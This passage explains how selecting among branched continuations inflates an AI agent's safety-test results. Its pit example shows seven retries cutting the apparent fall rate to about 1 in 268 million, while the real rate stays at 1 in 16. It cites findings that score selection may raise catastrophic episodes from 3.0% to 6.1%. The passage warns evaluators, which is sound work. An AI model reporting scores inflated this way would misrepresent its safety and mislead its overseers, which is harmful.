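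This kind of selection would make a safety test misleading. In the pit example, if a program plays seven independent continuations and keeps one in which the agent survives, the agent falls only when all seven fail, or about once in 268 million attempts. The agent's decisions haven't changed, and in a game that the program can't rewind, the agent would still fall once in 16 attempts.

Admoni and colleagues warn that branching can raise an agent's reported score without improving its policy. Selecting for a high score may not make the agent safer either. In an exploratory comparison between imperfectly matched groups of runs, the share of catastrophic episodes rose from 3.0% to 6.1%.
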